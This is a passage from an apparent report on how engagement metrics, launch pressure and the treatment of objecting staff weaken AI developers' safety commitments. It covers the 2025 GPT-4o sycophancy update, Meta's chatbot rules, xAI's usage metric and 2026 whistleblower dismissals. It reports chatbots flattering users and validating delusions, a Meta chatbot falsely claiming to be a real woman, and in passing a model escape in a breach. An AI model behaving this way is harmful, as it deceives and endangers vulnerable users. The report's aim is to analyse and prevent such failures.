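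The calculation assumes that staff submit bad requests as well as good ones. Staff who know the manager's standards may drop the bad ones before asking, and a strict manager's record will then look the same as a lenient one's. The assessor can tell them apart by asking the launch teams which exceptions they wanted but decided not to request. Teams under a strict manager will remember some, so a team that can't think of any after a year of hurried launches has probably learned that the manager approves every request.

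## Checking the metrics that teams are told to improve

A target can affect staff's choices all year, while pressure from a launch date lasts a few weeks. Product teams usually have a number to raise each quarter, such as the share of users who come back every week. This number is typically a proxy metric, a stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a developer that wants its chatbot to benefit people cannot measure the benefit directly, so it counts thumbs-up ratings or returning users.

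A team that pursues such a number can defeat a company promise without anyone deciding to break it. Suppose a developer has promised that its chatbot will be honest, and a product team tries five new versions and keeps the one with the highest user ratings. Users reward useful answers, but they also reward flattering ones. If usefulness and flattery vary independently between versions and roughly follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that comes from flattery is, on average,

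σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_U²)

where σ_F and σ_U are the amounts, in rating points, by which the versions typically differ in flattery and in usefulness. If the two amounts are equal, half of the winner's lead over the average version comes from flattery. If the versions differ three times as much in flattery, nine-tenths of it does. The team tried to pick the most useful version and largely picked the most flattering one, and next quarter it will start from there.

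### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

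The problem came from the reward signals that score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that staff had focused too much on short-term feedback.

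Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version. One was an A/B test, which compared a small number of users given the new version with users of the old one.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations that could block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | No reason to stop |
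| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not yet part of the launch process | None |

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now, since "slightly off" is a vague complaint and a company that held back every update that bothered somebody would release very little. But the testers had no measure of sycophancy to set against the A/B test, so their concerns were bound to look weak.

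Users complained within hours. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an extra stage for volunteers to try new versions early.

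The promise has no threshold and does not name the person who can block a launch. The best sign that it changed anything is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI rejecting a version for its behavior after it had won its A/B test.

### Usage targets at OpenAI

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any target for how much people used ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or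 week had become an important measure.

Engineers had made many versions of the April update and A/B tested a handful. Staff called the winner HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off.

The Times and OpenAI disagree about how specific that warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. In that case, OpenAI had identified the fault before launch, but its process failed to bring it to the people making the decision. An internal auditor could check the date of the channel's first message.

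Restoring the old version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, its March update, which Altman's comments suggest was also too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why an average can miss harm to a few people

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but had not yet been searching conversations for signs of distress.

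An A/B test would probably miss an increase in problems as rare as psychosis or mania. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of either, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, so this is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. But suppose a new version raised the rate by a fifth. In a test with 100,000 users on each version, the number showing signs would go from 70 to 84, and chance could easily produce that difference. Across all 800 million users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people. But the test would clearly show a small rise in daily use, because nearly every user in it provides information about that.

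Heavy use is also a doubtful sign of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use hurt them, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Even so, the result means that a product team could raise its usage figures by attracting more people who are doing badly.

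OpenAI replies that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Whether users return is a better measure than time spent, because it counts somebody who gets an answer in a minute and comes back the next day as a success. But HH, the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, also did better on this measure, because users returned to it more often.

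### What happened to the targets afterwards

GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside psychiatrists judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether anybody's bonus or rating depended on that goal.

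*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback of the kind that had contributed to the April failure. Staff called training on users' choices between pairs of answers "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. According to the article, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on LUPO improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use rose by what one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned against overusing them.

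Altman believed by December that OpenAI had dealt with the worst side effects, and he may have been right, since the company now had sycophancy tests it had lacked in April. But the commercial pressure was greater than in April. *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* (Jin, 2026) reported that the company had not reached 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had then missed several monthly revenue targets. An internal message of February 6, 2026, told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to *After code red, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth* (Business Today, 2026). A reviewer would want the sycophancy scores for every version OpenAI released between December and February, and the names of any versions it rejected.

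### Meta's chatbot rules

At Meta, the weakening appeared in the rules that staff used to train its chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* includes Meta's reply that the passages were erroneous and contradicted its policies. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

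So many approvals make an error seem unlikely, though people do sign long documents without reading every example. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), employees who had worked on the chatbots attributed the rules to the company's emphasis on engagement. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

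Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old whose mind had never fully recovered from a stroke. He fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman and given him an address. Meta's rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico later gave conflicting accounts of Zuckerberg's part. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that he approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. In March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. In another message, a colleague relayed Zuckerberg's view that Meta should block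 explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and the company says this proves the state has misrepresented him. The documents Reuters describes include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so both sides are relying on what other people said he wanted.

None of this reporting includes a numerical engagement target for the managers involved. They may not have needed one, because a chief executive who calls a product boring has told its managers what to improve. Reviewers would miss such criticism if they read only the written goals, so they should also ask managers what senior executives last criticised them for.

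Later in August 2025, Meta restricted its chatbots' romantic and sensitive conversations with teenagers, and a spokesperson conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026 Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers until it had built a new version. In August 2026, the judge in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to restrict its chatbots and pay $567 million, on top of $375 million in penalties that a jury had imposed in March. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta will appeal, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The case mainly concerned Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict does not establish why staff wrote the chatbot rules as they did.

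### User active seconds at xAI

The clearest account from 2026 of a usage metric at an AI developer is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It reports that Musk promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting. The metric measured how long people spent talking to xAI's chatbot, Grok. During the same period, xAI released sexualised companions instructed to hold users' attention and loosened its rules on training with sexual material. Staff at X, the social network that hosts Grok, repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people.

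Around the new year, Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Yet a team judged on growth would have scored well in January. Average daily downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of the month were 72% higher than in the same days of December. Its share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026).

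Curiosity about the news probably led to some of those downloads, and a new model may have led to others. The Post's sources connect the looser rules with the drive for users, but the article does not describe a meeting where somebody weighed a safeguard against user active seconds. xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and the company has since advertised for more safety staff.

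### Metrics in research and safety teams

Targets that don't involve users can also weaken a commitment. A research team judged on how many experiments it runs gains from switching off anything that slows the experiments down. If monitoring had an overhead like that of OpenAI's new system, a team with a fixed budget could run about 20% more experiments without it. Engineers with a target for using AI tools can reach it sooner by accepting the tools' code after a quick look. A team with a target benchmark score has reason to train on problems that resemble the benchmark, which makes the score a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

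Safety teams have metrics too, and the obvious one is the number of evaluations they complete. Suppose a team has 12 weeks to run either 12 easy tests that take a week each or 3 difficult ones that take four weeks each. Each easy test has a 2% chance of finding a serious fault, and each difficult one has a 20% chance.

| Plan | Evaluations completed | Chance of finding at least one serious fault |
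|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 12 | 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22% |
| Difficult tests | 3 | 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% |

The team that chooses easy tests reports four times as much work and is less than half as likely to find anything. Its members may choose these tests because they already know how to run them and can finish them within the quarter, rather than out of cynicism.

Other common measures have similar faults. If a team reports the percentage of known attacks that a model resists, discovering a new kind of attack lowers the figure. A team that reports the share of reviews finished on time is in the same position as the FDA's drug reviewers. A team can also score perfectly on tests that leave out the relevant danger. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests mostly covered malicious users, but HH's fault affected people who meant no harm.

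Counting findings that changed a model or delayed a launch is better, though it could tempt staff to exaggerate small faults. Managers can also ask someone outside the team to repeat a sample of passed tests with more time and more attempts. One advantage of Anthropic's goal of matching the outside participants in its bug bounty is that the team cannot reach it by choosing easier tests.

### How to check a team's metrics

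The check has four steps and works for product, research and safety teams. The reviewer should begin with the team that can change a model most easily.

1. Obtain the team's written goals for the current quarter and the two before it. Note which goals have numbers. "Grow weekly use by 3%" and "maintain high safety standards" may sit next to each other on the page, but managers can only tell whether the team achieved one of them.
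2. Find the number that the team reviews each week, from the dashboard or the first slide of its regular meeting. This may not match the written goals. If the two differ, the weekly number is probably the better guide to what staff think they will have to explain.
3. Ask which safety finding could outweigh that number, who would report it, and how bad it would have to be. Put the question separately to the head of the team and to a tester. If they give different answers, or if the answer is that people would discuss it, the team has no threshold.
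4. Look for a past case in which a safety finding did outweigh the number. The rejected version must have been ahead on the team's metric. Rejecting a version that users disliked anyway proves nothing, because the metric would have eliminated it.

If a reviewer had done this at OpenAI in early April 2025, the third step would have exposed the problem. The company's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it and nobody had agreed on an acceptable level. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so technical difficulty does not explain the omission.

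### A new model that gains 3% in weekly use

An imaginary developer has 100 million weekly users. It gives a new model to 100,000 people and compares them with 100,000 others who use the old one. Staff also test each model in 200 simulated conversations with distressed users and count those in which the model encourages a dangerous belief.

| | Old model | New model | Threshold | Whose goal it is |
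|---|---|---|---|---|
| People active that week | 60.0% | 61.8% | 3% growth | Product team |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 8 of 200 (4%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | None | Nobody's |

Weekly use has risen by 3%, which was the team's goal, and there are too many users for chance to plausibly explain the rise. Harmful conversations have also become more common, but in samples of 200, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the models were equally safe. The head of product can truthfully tell the launch meeting that the rise in use is statistically significant and the rise in harmful conversations is not. The safety lead has no rule to cite for delaying the launch, so the model is released.

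If the loss is real, and one user in a thousand has such a conversation each week, the new model will give harmful answers to about 3,000 more people every week. At little extra cost, the developer could have run 900 simulated conversations per model instead of 200, which would have given it about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It also needed to agree on a threshold before anyone saw the results. Suppose the rule had been that a model must wait if it gave harmful answers in more than 5% of 900 conversations. A model with a true rate of 7% would fail about 99% of the time. The rule would also hold back a model with a true rate of 4% about 6% of the time, by chance. The head of product could still ask for an exception, but would have to do so explicitly, for a model that had failed, and a reviewer could later find the request.

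## Checking what happens to employees who object

A threshold for harmful answers helps only if somebody is willing to report that a model has failed it. Whoever does so may annoy a manager, miss a promotion or lose their job, and colleagues will notice. These consequences discourage people from objecting, even though no company writes them into a pay plan. In the multitask model, they lower b₂, the reward for safety work, for everyone who might later have a problem to report.

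Employees decide whether to object based on what they expect to lose. The employee with $4 million of unvested equity would lose all of it if her employer dismissed her. If she puts the chance of dismissal for objecting at 1%, her expected loss is $40,000. Suppose a security guard then escorts out a colleague who had raised safety concerns, and she raises her estimate to 5%. Her expected loss is now $200,000. The company may have dismissed him for his views or for stealing data, but she doesn't know which. An employer that keeps its good reasons for a dismissal secret can therefore frighten its staff as much as one that retaliates.

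### How to measure the price

Exit terms are the easiest part to check because they are in writing. A confidentiality clause forbids former staff to reveal private information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if they use only public facts. The reviewer should read the standard severance agreement and the equity plan rules to find out whether departing employees must sign such a clause to keep shares they already own, and whether the company can bar them from later share sales.

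The use of reporting channels is hard to interpret. If nobody has reported a concern in two years, staff may have had none, or they may not trust the channel. The reviewer can ask a dozen employees how they would report a skipped test and what they think would happen next. If there are reports, it is useful to know how many people gave their names, how long they waited for an answer, and whether anything changed.

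The reviewer should then find out what happened to the employees who reported concerns. Suppose 40 employees raised a safety concern last year and ten have since left, while only 10% of comparable staff leave in a year. If those 40 employees had left at the same 10% rate, there would be about a 0.5% chance of ten or more departures. But unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to leave, so the reviewer should separate dismissals from resignations and compare each person's performance ratings before and after the report.

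Employees' later careers indicate how much objecting harmed them in the long term, but the careers that are easiest to trace are misleading. Someone who objects publicly may become well known and find new work because of it. Only personnel records can identify those who objected internally and left quietly.

An employee's equity at risk includes unvested shares, vested shares the company could take back under the exit terms, and shares the employee could not sell after leaving. The amount can change from week to week, so someone with $250,000 of shares vesting on Friday has a strong reason to wait until Monday to raise a concern.

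### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned, but he still refused. After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and said it would release past employees from the agreements.

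Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the terms. But if every departing employee signs, the company has no reason to take back equity, so the threat could have worked without ever being carried out. Better evidence would be how many departing employees signed and how many of those later criticised the company.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they described themselves as "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the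 board, regulators and independent experts, and to support "a culture of open criticism".

Its last request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". This is the hardest request for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other processes have failed, and because details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. But without a right like this, a company can keep a warning from becoming public by delaying its response.

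About half of the signatories were anonymous, including all those who still worked at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Jacob Hilton, a former employee who gave his name, credited OpenAI for changing its exit terms. He added that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 took a much smaller risk because some of their leaders signed it too.

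### The executive who opposed adult content

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned adult-content feature and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the dismissal came within weeks of her objection. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

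The timing of her dismissal is weaker evidence than it looks, because objecting to risky products is part of a safety executive's job. If she objects every month or two, almost any dismissal will come within weeks of an objection. The date of the male employee's complaint would be more useful. A complaint made before she opposed the feature would support OpenAI's account, unless the company ignored it for months and acted only after she objected. A director should also find out who investigated the complaint and what OpenAI did in other cases with similar findings.

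Both explanations could be partly true. A company may have real grounds for dismissing someone but act on them only because that person has become inconvenient.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. His equity would have started vesting two months later. In a post with more than 115 million views, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

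Giving up the equity is evidence that Coxon believed what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. His OpenAI shares gave him some financial reason to damage a competitor. That motive is an unconvincing explanation for a warning about the whole industry, which could have hurt OpenAI's value too.

Coxon's account favours Anthropic on whether it was breaking its commitments. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

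*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. If a senior employee can say this in public, speaking out at Anthropic probably carries little risk for people of his rank. A new tester might face more risk. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by October 5, Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing at the request of the council's speaker.

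### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining it from outside. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

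The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it.

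Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. The three dismissed employees deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. A leaker might well use that setting, but so do many people who care about privacy. If most of OpenAI's safety staff use it, finding it on three phones is almost no evidence of leaking. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the employees.

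OpenAI had reasons to be strict about secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that the dismissals came two days after Brockman signed an accord promising cooperation with outside evaluators. This looks bad, but a company can welcome evaluators and still punish staff who give them material through an unapproved route. The dispute depends on whether the three researchers did that, and OpenAI has not published the evidence.

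Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. An independent lawyer with access to the personnel files could also check which written rule each person had broken, when the investigation began, and how OpenAI had treated people outside the safety teams who broke the same rule. OpenAI's logs should also record when Wang opened the email and when she reported it. Koch says she reported it within minutes.

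The researchers wrote in their letter that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals, it now has to persuade its remaining staff that they will not lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator.

### How much these cases prove

The people in these cases chose to object in public, so they probably have stronger views than their colleagues, more savings and better chances of finding another job. Some also have a grievance, or a new career that depends on their warning. None of this makes them wrong, but their opinions are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks.

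Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose that 20 people at one developer have a serious concern and half of them speak up. At a second developer, 200 people have a serious concern, but only one in twenty speaks up. Outsiders hear from ten people at each, even though the second developer has ten times as many worried employees and objecting there is much riskier.

Some employees who won't object openly will talk to journalists anonymously. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios in November 2026 about whether future models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. But journalists choose whom to call, and worried people are more likely to answer. An anonymous survey of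 all staff would give a better estimate of how common these concerns are, if a body outside management ran it and published the response rate.

Confidentiality can favour either side. Dismissed employees can describe their own treatment, while a company that answers in detail may expose private personnel information. When OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, the detailed account came from him, as thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI #8*. But the company holds the documents and chooses which to release.

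All the dismissals described here were at OpenAI, but that does not establish that it treats objectors worse than its competitors do. OpenAI attracts more press attention than most of them, and a developer with a tiny safety team has fewer people who might object. The written exit terms from 2024 are the strongest evidence here because readers don't have to guess at a motive. The two disputed sets of dismissals in 2026 are weak evidence of retaliation, though they probably led other staff to expect worse consequences for objecting.

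### Protections already in force

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at frontier AI developers. They can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, and the developer may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. But the danger has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

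The law also protects employees who report that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, an employee can report a broken promise without having to prove that the breach could kill anyone. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors every quarter. A director can begin by asking for the last four quarterly summaries.

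*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut this presumption, and it helps only employees whose reports the law already protects.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office has its own reporting channel. The directive can also protect people who go to the press, for instance when danger is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report a missing assessment before any harm occurs. An employee in San Francisco would probably find these rights hard to use, since a European court cannot easily restore a job in California.

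OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Such company policies can protect employees more than the law does, but each company interprets its own policy and can revise it.

### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked that bill the next month because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass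 defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). A House draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on whistleblowers.

In September, a coalition of AI regulation supporters that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that whistleblower protections deserved attention, but left them out of its minimum demands. Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

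The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. They could report it to a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager with authority to investigate. To win a retaliation case, they would only have to show that the report contributed to their punishment. This would help when the employer also had other motives, as may have happened with the dismissed executive.

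Employees who win a claim under the bill could get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages. For AI staff, double back pay may be less generous than it sounds, because much of their pay is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay would be between $479,000 and $624,000 for each year out of work, roughly what the engineer would have earned anyway. The value of lost unvested shares could be much larger, and courts have not settled whether employees can recover it. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity explicitly.

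They also want it to protect visa holders, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and evaluators such as METR's staff, who work for a different employer. Koch, who runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, helped write this analysis, the article by Sayidali and colleagues, and the commentary on OpenAI's dismissals. The analysis describes the gaps in enough detail for readers to check them against the bill, but employers would probably object to some of the remedies, such as fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

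### Which cases these laws would have covered

| Case | California's SB 53 | Federal bill as drafted | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Not yet in force; a contract could no longer stop safety staff from making protected reports to officials | Would override his agreement for reports to regulators or Congress | Warning the public |
| OpenAI executive, January 2026 | Probably not, since her concerns were far from the catastrophic threshold | Possibly, if she described a specific danger to children | Objections to a product that is merely unwise |
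| Coxon, September 2026 | No, because nobody punished him | No, for the same reason | Equity that a person gives up by resigning |
| Three OpenAI researchers, October 2026 | Only for qualifying concerns they raised internally or with officials | Same channels, but a lower threshold for danger | Talking to outside evaluators |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on outside audits. Developers increasingly invite evaluators in, but neither law clearly protects an employee who tells an evaluator something management wanted to leave out.

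### When the feared harm is not yet illegal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that these laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body.

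SB 53 covers part of this gap by making a developer's own framework enforceable, but it deals well with only one of the three forms of erosion, a breach of the framework, which an employee can report. A company that openly weakens its framework has generally done nothing unlawful. The hypothetical team that gives a model one attempt at each task instead of ten may not have broken any rule either, unless the framework specifies the number of attempts.

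Grassley's bill would cover more dangers, but it protects a report about danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues want to remove this condition, because a company could point to even a superficial response and argue that the employee was not protected. A general fear of future AI systems, like Coxon's, would probably not be specific enough under either version.

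These laws also don't help an employee whose company ignores the warning but punishes no one. The two OpenAI employees who unsuccessfully asked for better monitoring before the Hugging Face breach do not appear to have lost their jobs. Without waiting for Congress, a board could let staff report any shortcut in a promised test, legal or not, to a named director who must answer in writing by a fixed date.

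## Judging whether individual incentives were the cause

Suppose a reviewer finds that a tester whose bonus depended on a launch cut her test short. The bonus may have led her to do it. But if the chief executive had ordered every team to finish by Friday, a colleague on a flat salary would have cut the test short too, and changing the tester's bonus would not have prevented it.

Finding an incentive proves little, because incentives to ship are common. Suppose 80% of teams at AI developers have goals tied to a launch. Every team that cut a test because of its launch goal has such a goal, but so would about 80% of teams that cut a test for another reason. Finding the goal therefore multiplies the odds that it was the cause by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. The reviewer needs evidence that would look different if something else had caused the cut.

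### Six explanations for a weakened commitment

| Explanation | What the reviewer should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | People who gain more from a shortcut take it more often than colleagues in the same job | Staff with nothing to gain make the same choice |
| A deliberate choice by leaders | An instruction, budget or vote from the top that came before the staff acted | Leaders learn of the shortcut later and reverse it |
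| Competition between companies | The commitment weakens when rivals catch up and recovers when they agree to match it | It weakens while the company has a comfortable lead |
| Changes in hiring | Support for the commitment falls as new staff arrive | Long-serving staff lead the change |
| A sincere change of view | Dated arguments for the change from before it became profitable, and stricter rules wherever the new view calls for them | The new view only ever relaxes rules |
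| Lack of capacity | Other teams also go short of people, time or computing power | The company has the resources and gives them to other work |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Competition affects a company only through the people who respond to it, and a chief executive who owns billions of dollars of shares has a personal stake in every deliberate choice. A reviewer can rarely tell how much a top leader's decision was influenced by judgement and how much by wealth. It is easier to judge whether a different pay plan for anyone at the company would have changed the outcome.

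### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

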